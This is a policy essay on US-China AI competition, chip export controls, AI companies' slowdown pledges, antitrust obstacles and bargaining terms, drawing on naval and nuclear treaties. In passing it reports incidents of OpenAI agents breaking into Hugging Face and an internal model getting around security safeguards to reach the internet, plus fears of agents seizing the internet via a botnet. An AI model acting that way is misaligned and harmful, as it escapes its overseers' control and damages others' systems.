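A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. China was a rival in both years, but the politics had changed by December 2026, partly because a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive had hurt the company's standing in Washington. As with Japanese television, domestic politics helped decide whether worry about a competitor became policy.

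Whether the controls make sense depends largely on what China can buy or build without American chips. In the earlier example, where each unit of the buyer's gain reduces security by 0.5 units, refusing the sale gives up 4 units of income and prevents 5 units of harm. Once Chinese-made chips can supply more than a fifth of the buyer's gain, the income lost by refusing exceeds the harm prevented.

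Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant factor that could close the gap and that America could control. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also notes that executives at leading Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage. Their complaints are good evidence because the executives have no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

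Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, argues that export controls are creating the competitor they are meant to prevent. In 1998 he voted for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He sees the same thing happening with Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

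Huawei can grow fast and still fall further behind Nvidia, so the two sets of figures are compatible. The argument depends on the share of China's needs that Huawei could meet, and neither set measures that, because Nvidia's world output is far more than it would ever sell to China. The satellite comparison is also imperfect. A rival supply chain will take longer to build for chips, because chip-making depends on equipment from a few companies in allied countries. But the satellite case does show that controls give foreign buyers and makers a lasting reason to avoid American parts.

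Chip controls can also harm the United States outside the chip market. China can restrict the rare earths that American companies need for missiles and drones, and the two governments have had a truce over them since 2025. The Cairo Review raises the worse possibility that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not, if it believed that American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made there. The comparison with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan is imperfect, because an army short of chips does not stop working within months. Still, the more decisive people say AI will be, the stronger China's motive to act becomes.

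### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei and Anthropic want the United States to slow its own AI development and widen its lead over China at the same time. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its controls and is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic prefers the wide lead partly for safety reasons. It expects companies in a close race to release models without adequate testing, and governments to delay regulation for fear of falling behind.

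In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow the rate at which their models improve. He said coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but accepted that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone. If China kept its present speed and the United States worked at half of its own, a seven-month lead would last 14 months and a 24-month lead would last 48 months.

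Amodei's basic plan is consistent. A wider lead allows a longer slowdown, and the measures he proposes (tighter chip controls, less smuggling and unauthorised copying of models) would slow China without speeding up the United States. Widening the lead by speeding up recursive self-improvement would be inconsistent, because he wants to restrain it.

But the plan doesn't define a big enough lead. Amodei wants it to be "as large as possible". For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and found no clear answer. She points out that Americans keep saying China is catching up, even though tests have consistently shown it behind, and that they look for its advantages elsewhere, in electricity, talent or data. If she is right, officials could keep demanding a bigger lead however much it grew, and the slowdown would never begin.

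The plan has a more serious problem with reaching an agreement with China. Anthropic thinks safety talks will go best if the United States is far ahead, because it will have more influence. In Roussel's model, a large lead makes it safe for the leader to pause but gives the follower more reason to race. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it in second place permanently, and that the United States must be ready to back its offer of a mutual deal with a threat of "throttling".

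A threat could in principle get China to agree to a joint slowdown. Suppose the slowdown would gain China 10 units in safety but lose it 15 in position, so it refuses. A penalty of 8 for refusing would make signing the better choice, but only if China could avoid the penalty by signing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whether or not China cooperates, they give it no reason to cooperate. His June essay leaves the democratic coalition open to any country that meets its standards, but one standard is rejecting AI-powered repression. The Chinese government would presumably see that as a demand to change how it rules.

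### How China responded

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the gap. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that the measures would help Anthropic's business because it competes with Chinese open-source models. That is true, but Anthropic also gives up sales by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

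*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, reported similar views. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, thought the companies calling for a slowdown wanted others to slow down while they themselves kept going, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy, said Americans assume that another country would push them down if it got ahead. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called for open development of AI and warned against confrontation and "vicious competition".

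The Global Times chose these experts, and the Chinese government has an obvious interest in ending the controls. In July it denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the experts' main complaint is what Grieco would expect from any government in China's position, and it does not depend on who makes it. The American commentator Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, found a contradiction in the same essay and asked how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

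The objections in these responses are to the controls and the permanent gap, so they don't rule out a slowdown on equal terms. But they don't show that China would accept one either, since its officials did not propose equal terms.

### Would slowing down help China?

The American government's objection to a moratorium is almost the opposite of China's. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

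ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the assumption that China would keep its pace if America slowed, because Chinese developers progress quickly partly by following American ones. They train on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation), adopt methods that others have paid to test, and buy training data after its price has fallen. The think tank IFP estimated that America's advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half.

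The effect on the American lead would depend on how the United States slowed down. If developers held finished models back for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the real gap might not shrink. If the government limited the computing power that American developers use for research, the lead would shrink, though ChinaTalk doubts it would disappear. These estimates rest on little data about how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American developers are trying to prevent distillation, and if they succeed, Chinese progress will depend less on American progress.

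In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to watch. He puts America's advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. A leading American developer has around 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore give up about 70 per cent of its research computing power and still match the Chinese company's pace. He adds that haste can itself cause delays, since OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release.

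Parrack's case is reassuring only while the computing advantage lasts. He considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. Chip controls and a slowdown therefore support each other more than Chinese critics acknowledge. Without the controls, the United States would be less able to slow down alone and would need an agreement more.

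### How much room companies have

Many of the precautions AI companies could take would barely affect competition between states. An extra week of testing, or having outside evaluators work in a developer's offices, would slow development only slightly. Even if developers with a seven-month lead over China worked 10 per cent more slowly, and China did not slow down at all, China would need almost six years to catch up. A company that says it cannot run a safety test because of China is probably worried about a domestic competitor.

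A deep slowdown, to half speed, would use up the same lead in 14 months. After that, companies would need a wider lead or an agreement between the two governments. They may also need official permission well before then. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and require government support, which an administration that believes every month counts has little reason to give.

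Companies have some influence over that belief. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen whom Stan quotes, observed that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Amodei describes AI this way when he argues for chip controls. The more officials accept that description, the harder it will be for him to persuade them that an American company should be free to slow down.

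## What did AI companies do about slowing down in 2026?

In 2026 several AI companies called for a slower pace and some delayed their own work. We can compare what they did with two predictions. A company that wants profit should accept a limit on every developer if the limit saves it money or reduces a danger they share. A company that wants to rank above its rivals should refuse a limit that keeps it behind and, if it leads, should slow down only as much as it can without losing its lead.

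| | Wants profit | Wants rank and leads | Wants rank and follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on every developer | Accepts if it gains more than it loses | Accepts if its lead survives | Refuses unless the limit narrows the gap |
| A delay of its own | Accepts if the delay pays for itself | Accepts if the delay is shorter than its lead | Refuses |

Endorsing a limit is weak evidence of either motive, because an executive risks almost nothing by supporting a limit that he doubts anyone will impose. A company's decision to delay its own work is better evidence. Suppose a delay costs a company 4 units in lost sales, saves it 5 by preventing accidents, and lets its rival gain 6. The delay is worth 1 − 6r to the company, where r is the weight it puts on its rival's gain. A company that cares only about its own profit would delay, but one with an r above about 0.17 would not. If both companies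 delayed and neither lost sales to the other, each would gain 5, and both would agree at any r below 1.

### Warnings and pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

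This change looks like concern for rank, but a company that wanted only profit might also have made it, because falling behind could lose it customers. A company that cared only about safety might have made it too, if it expected a competitor to build the dangerous model anyway.

In June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Fudan University's summary of the argument, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety goals. The pause would therefore start only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, with effective verification.

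That condition protects a company from having to hold back alone, but it also lets one important laboratory prevent the pause by refusing to join.

In July, employees of several leading developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The AI Daily Brief notes that the signatories were individuals, so the letter did not commit any company to anything.

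The letter also did not ask for a halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car that is already going 65 miles an hour.

The first pauses that year followed accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its other development and suspended work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI announced on 18 August that the training pause had lasted two weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI also cancelled a release.

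Anthropic, which had had similar but less severe incidents, paused some of its own training that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. But he wanted frontier developers to pace their work predictably and in a way outsiders could verify, instead of making "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

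A company has good reason to pause and repair a model that escapes, even if it cares a lot about rank. Suppose OpenAI would lose 100 units from another escape, and two weeks of repairs cut the chance of one from 20 to 10 per cent. The repairs would save it 10 units on average. If it lost 4 units in sales during the pause, it would still come out 6 ahead, so at r = 1 the pause would be worth taking as long as its rival gained less than 6. These pauses are therefore good evidence that the companies feared more accidents, but poor evidence of how they would treat a limit that mainly protects other people.

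### The September essay and its supporters

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In 2023 he had thought that slowing down made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

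His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to only the first of the three steps, the one a company can take without worrying about what its competitors do.

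Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

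Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed a few days later. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Amodei had written that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This should appeal more to a leader, which would stay ahead, than to a follower that wants a higher rank. Meta, Google and SpaceXAI were all behind Anthropic and OpenAI in that month's Artificial Analysis ranking, but of the three, only Meta's reaction fits this expectation.

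This is only slight evidence against concern for rank, because neither Hassabis nor Musk gave anything up by agreeing. Berkowitz noted that the companies still had to settle what "slow" meant. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they govern.

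OpenAI and Anthropic have since given evaluators access, but thezvi reports that it is less than the full access an employee would have. He argues that even a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect, which makes access expensive and annoying to provide. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control. It should be less serious for AI companies, because they can sue an evaluator who leaks their methods, but it evidently remains.

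### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

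Officials and company representatives met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what the companies agreed to:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for controls that keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways |
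| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Had an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance (an aim, not a firm commitment) |

These milestones concern how well a company monitors its models, and a company could meet all of them while developing AI as fast as it can. That may be why Meta signed even though Zuckerberg had just argued against a general slowdown. Promising to hire an auditor hardly changes a company's competitive position, so companies that care about their position have little reason to refuse.

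The Accord also leaves each company to run its own controls. Amodei has called for common safety standards, and OpenAI's leaders later proposed shared ones. OpenAI had already argued for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. These are all proposals, far short of a joint body that writes and enforces standards for its members.

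### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January (Associated Press report, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

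Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic had moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of the announcement, the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

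Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index was about seven weeks, which supports his view. If Anthropic is working at twice its old speed, as METR estimated, six weeks now equal about 12 at the old pace. But that overstates the loss, because Anthropic can keep doing research and improving its existing models while pretraining is paused.

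Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait.

How much a company is slowed by waiting to use a new model depends on how much better that model is at research than the last one, which researchers can keep using in the meantime. If the new model would make them 20 per cent faster, the company loses just under three days of work at the old speed during a 14-day wait, and 12 to 18 days during a wait of 60 to 90 days. If it would double their speed, the company loses 14 days and 60 to 90 days over the same waits. The rule therefore slows a company only slightly while AI adds a little to the pace of research,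 and slows it most in the runaway case the rule is meant to prevent.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards, as well as limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would change over time. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. But Anthropic had already delayed a model when Altman and Brockman proposed these future limits.

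Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and Google claimed that the last one topped a ranking of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Meta also released a cheap model for repetitive tasks in November.

These releases show that Hassabis's endorsement in September had no visible effect on how often Google released models. He may still have been sincere, because nobody had set a limit, and in a prisoner's dilemma even a developer that wants a limit will race until there is one.

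Anthropic's delay fits the prediction for a profit-seeking company if it expected to benefit from better security. It also fits the prediction for a leader that cares about rank, since Anthropic was back in first place on the Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic had only just overtaken Google, and a leader that cared mainly about staying ahead would have chosen a safer time for a six-week delay. Anthropic may have had better unreleased models, though outsiders cannot check this.

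### Why companies cannot simply agree

Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has long read it as covering only unreasonable restraints, and Holland & Knight describes two ways judges decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the *per se* rule, some kinds of agreement are illegal whatever their effects, including price-fixing and agreements between competitors to restrict output that have no other purpose. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits of a legitimate collaboration.

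A pact to slow AI could count as a restriction of output, because the companies would be limiting the quality or pace of what they produce. The firm's lawyers think that if a court applied the *per se* rule, a safety argument probably wouldn't save the pact. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

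An agreement's form therefore strongly affects how easily companies can defend it under antitrust law. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research only partial protection. A company can avoid the problem by admitting embedded evaluators, which requires no agreement with its competitors.

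The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by agreeing, mostly on 12 September, to slow development. They argue that rival companies have no right to decide together that competing is too dangerous, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

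The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together. They say that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also reports. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they cite the employees' July letter as a sign that talks began months earlier. Employees who publicly call for coordination may therefore add to their employers' legal risk.

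To win, the plaintiffs will presumably have to show that the companies had an agreement, not just similar opinions. Four executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially since Google kept releasing models.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to split from the other defendants and move its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to allow the split. That decision was about who stays in the case and does not settle whether a slowdown would be illegal.

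Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and wrote in September that the government should mediate between the companies, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on safety. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", so a waiver from his administration looked unlikely.

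Some lawyers agree at least partly with Altman. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). This is compatible with Holland & Knight's warning, because companies can probably test models together or share information about attacks without a waiver, while an agreement to train more slowly carries more legal risk.

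The companies also face a suit that demands the opposite. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If they won, the order would limit all five companies more strictly than any of them has proposed. None would have to trust the others to stop, but the order would not bind developers elsewhere.

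Competition law makes the companies' motives harder to judge. A company that would slow down with its competitors and a company that would refuse can both blame the law for the lack of an agreement. Neither can use that excuse to avoid supporting legislation, because companies may lawfully lobby for it and everyone would have to obey it. How each company lobbies on a bill with a waiting period would be better evidence of its motives than anything its chief executive has posted. Amodei has promised to make such legislation a priority.

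### Words, delays and limits

The table below sorts the steps companies took in 2026 by how much each step commits a company to do. It leaves out the employees' letter because no company signed it. Another reader might group some of the pauses differently.

| Kind of step | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public calls for a slower pace | 7 | Anthropic's proposal in June; Amodei's two essays; endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis; Altman and Brockman's essay |
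| A company's own delays | 8 | OpenAI's pauses after July and in September, and its cancelled release; Anthropic's summer pauses, six-week delay, hold on releases and 14-day wait; Meta's delay of Muse |
| Joint promises that leave the pace alone | 1 | The White House Accord |
| Binding limits on the pace of every developer | 0 | |

Three companies made all eight delays, and at least three of the delays followed accidents. Google and SpaceXAI said they supported a slowdown, but neither appears in the second row.

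The absence of binding limits would be expected if companies cared about rank, but also if they wanted only profit, since they could not lawfully agree to such limits themselves and the administration did not want to make the agreement for them. The delays are more informative, because a company with a very high r would not have taken the voluntary ones unless it gained something else from them.

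### What else the companies gained

The security incidents explain OpenAI's pauses well, but they explain Anthropic's six-week delay less directly. Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay, though he gave the Hugging Face attack in September as one of his two reasons for slowing down at all.

A stock listing could push a company towards slowing down or away from it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) named profit among the obstacles to a slowdown, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had been racing towards record-breaking listings. OpenAI then put off going public until at least 2027, and Altman said it could do its safety work better as a private company. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion.

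Anthropic announced its delay 11 days later, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Other news may have moved the price, and one day's trading is weak evidence. But if investors did reward the delay, holding back alone hurts a company less than the prisoner's dilemma assumes, and other companies would have a selfish reason to copy Anthropic even without an agreement.

The delay fits poorly with The American Conservative's explanation that developers want to spend less on training. Anthropic had just completed the largest initial public offering on record, so it was not short of money. Delaying a training run by six weeks also only delays most of its cost. A lasting industry-wide slowdown could save far more, but Anthropic can't get those savings by itself.

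Fear of harsher rules better explains what the companies did in September. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A company that expects some law has good reason to suggest a milder one. This is still a profit motive, but it leads companies to accept a limit that applies to all of them.

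Critics suspect that the established companies want rules to hold back smaller competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules aimed at developers that can afford large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and keep others out, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei's proposals would not apply to a start-up that builds products on another company's model. But a company trying to reach the frontier for the first time would have to pay for audits, tests and evaluators before it had the revenue of a leading company.

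Le Pogam's argument works less well for the waiting period, which would apply when a developer has trained a significantly more capable model, because that developer will usually be one of the leaders. It also can't explain a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself, unless Anthropic thought credibility in Washington was worth a six-week delay. That is possible, since Sacks had said that he would believe the companies only if they slowed down first, and Anthropic announced its delay 11 weeks later.

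Anthropic may also want to lead for a reason that has little to do with money. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company shows that good practices are possible and competitors copy them. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He believes this works best for the company in front, although being in front also speeds up the whole field.

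thezvi objects that a company which races in order to set an example gives others a reason to race as well, and that it can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts the last point in part, since he thinks the effect is weaker from second place but does not disappear.

If Amodei means what he writes, Anthropic has a positive r for the sake of safety. It would refuse some limits that a company interested only in profit would accept, because it would lose influence as well as sales if it lost first place. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can check this in the case of the six-week delay by seeing whether Anthropic extends it if a competitor moves ahead before January.

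## What terms make an agreement acceptable to rivals who watch each other's position?

A government or company that refuses a limit because it would fall behind may accept the same limit on other terms. In the earlier example, an agreement gave A 9 units and B 3, and B refused if r, the weight it put on A's gain, was above 1/3. If r is 0.6, B's utility is 3 − 0.6 × 9 = −2.4, so B prefers no deal, although the two sides would together gain 12 units.

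A can change B's mind by paying it. If A hands over t units, B's utility becomes

(3 + t) − 0.6(9 − t) = 1.6t − 2.4,

which is positive when t is more than 1.5. After a payment of 2, A keeps 7 and B has 5, and both are better off than with no deal. Each unit is worth 1.6 to B because it makes B richer and A poorer at the same time.

A has the same reason to be reluctant. If its r is also 0.6, each unit it pays leaves it 1.6 worse off, and it will pay at most 4.5. Any payment between 1.5 and 4.5 therefore suits both. Two rivals with the same r can agree on any split that gives each of them more than r/(1 + r) of the total. That threshold is 37.5 per cent at r = 0.6 and about 47 per cent at r = 0.9, so the split has to be closer to equal when they care more about position.

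### When the payment fails

A may be unable to divide what it gains. Suppose 8 of its 9 units of gain come from being the only state with a certain weapon. A can't share the weapon without losing that advantage, and the other 1 unit is less than the 1.5 that B needs. A could offer something from outside the deal, such as access to its markets, but B won't accept this if it expects A to use the weapon against it.

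The timing of the payment can also be a problem. If A promises to pay 2 units after receiving its 9, B's utility is 0.8 if A pays and −2.4 if it doesn't. B signs only if it thinks A is at least 75 per cent likely to pay. A promise of 4 units lowers that threshold to 37.5 per cent but gives A more reason to break the promise.

Compensating the follower in full in advance has the opposite weakness because, as Stafford and Trager point out, the follower can then go back to racing. Compensating it in stages, as with the shared discoveries in their model, avoids this as long as the leader has a reason to continue. They also mention letting the follower use the leader's technology without learning how it works, which for AI could mean access to a model over the internet.

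The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not at first compensate countries without nuclear weapons for agreeing to it. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. The superpowers then added two articles protecting and promoting the exchange of civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968.

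The civilian nuclear help offered in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave countries knowledge useful for building weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although one of the studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The problem would probably be worse with AI, because the technology a leader shared would be closer to the technology it wanted to limit.

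### Fixed ratios

Negotiators can also write the ranking into the agreement, so that each side knows how far behind it can fall. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for capital ships, the largest warships. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, it capped the United States and Britain at 525,000 tons each and Japan at 60 percent of that, or 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70 percent, while the US Navy had preferred 50 percent.

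Japan had good reasons to accept third place. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, and Japanese moderates worried about the cost of a naval race, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Reducing two fleets in proportion narrows the numerical gap between them. If one side has 1,000 ships and the other 600, halving both cuts the gap from 400 to 200. Japan also had to consider that, without a treaty, the much richer United States might outbuild it by more than 5 to 3.

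The treaty also gave Japan a side payment in security instead of money. It stopped the three powers from expanding many of their Pacific bases, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan. Many American naval officers disliked this term because they feared for the Philippines and Guam.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, described the new policy as "discontinuance of the ratio system" in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan wanted one upper limit for all three navies, and Saito said it would discard half of its own navy to get one. But a common limit that low would have required a larger cut from the United States. If it had been half of Japan's allowance for capital ships, Japan would have given up 157,500 tons and the United States 367,500.

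Secretary of State Hull (1934) gave the American reply in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. He accepted that every nation was entitled to equal security but denied that this required equal armaments, because nations have different defensive needs. The United States had two oceans to patrol. Both governments could therefore claim to want equality, and inspecting ships could not have settled whether equal security or equal armaments was fair. A Japanese statement of the time also admitted that prestige was involved, which suggests that fear of attack was not the only reason Japan cared about its rank.

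The exit clause in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was useful because it gave the other powers time to prepare. After Japan gave formal notice that it would leave, the limits stayed in force for two years, until the end of 1936. But the treaty's ratio covered only some types of ship, and the signatories soon began a new race in cruisers.

A ratio for AI would be harder to agree on. Parrack put America's advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. Suppose the United States expects to keep that advantage, while China expects to cut it to four to one within a few years. The United States will want a ratio of at least nine to one, and China will want at most four to one. They can agree only if the shared benefit of the limit is large enough for at least one of them to accept a worse ratio than it expects without an agreement.

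### Ceilings on things that can be counted

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to a 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile launchers for five years under unequal ceilings. The United States could go from 656 submarine launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but each had to retire older launchers as it added new ones (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The United States could accept the lower ceiling partly because it was ahead in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

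Satellites could check compliance with the SALT I Interim Agreement without inspectors on the ground, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's checks, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). This largely avoided the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they were harder to count, but had to settle for stating that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

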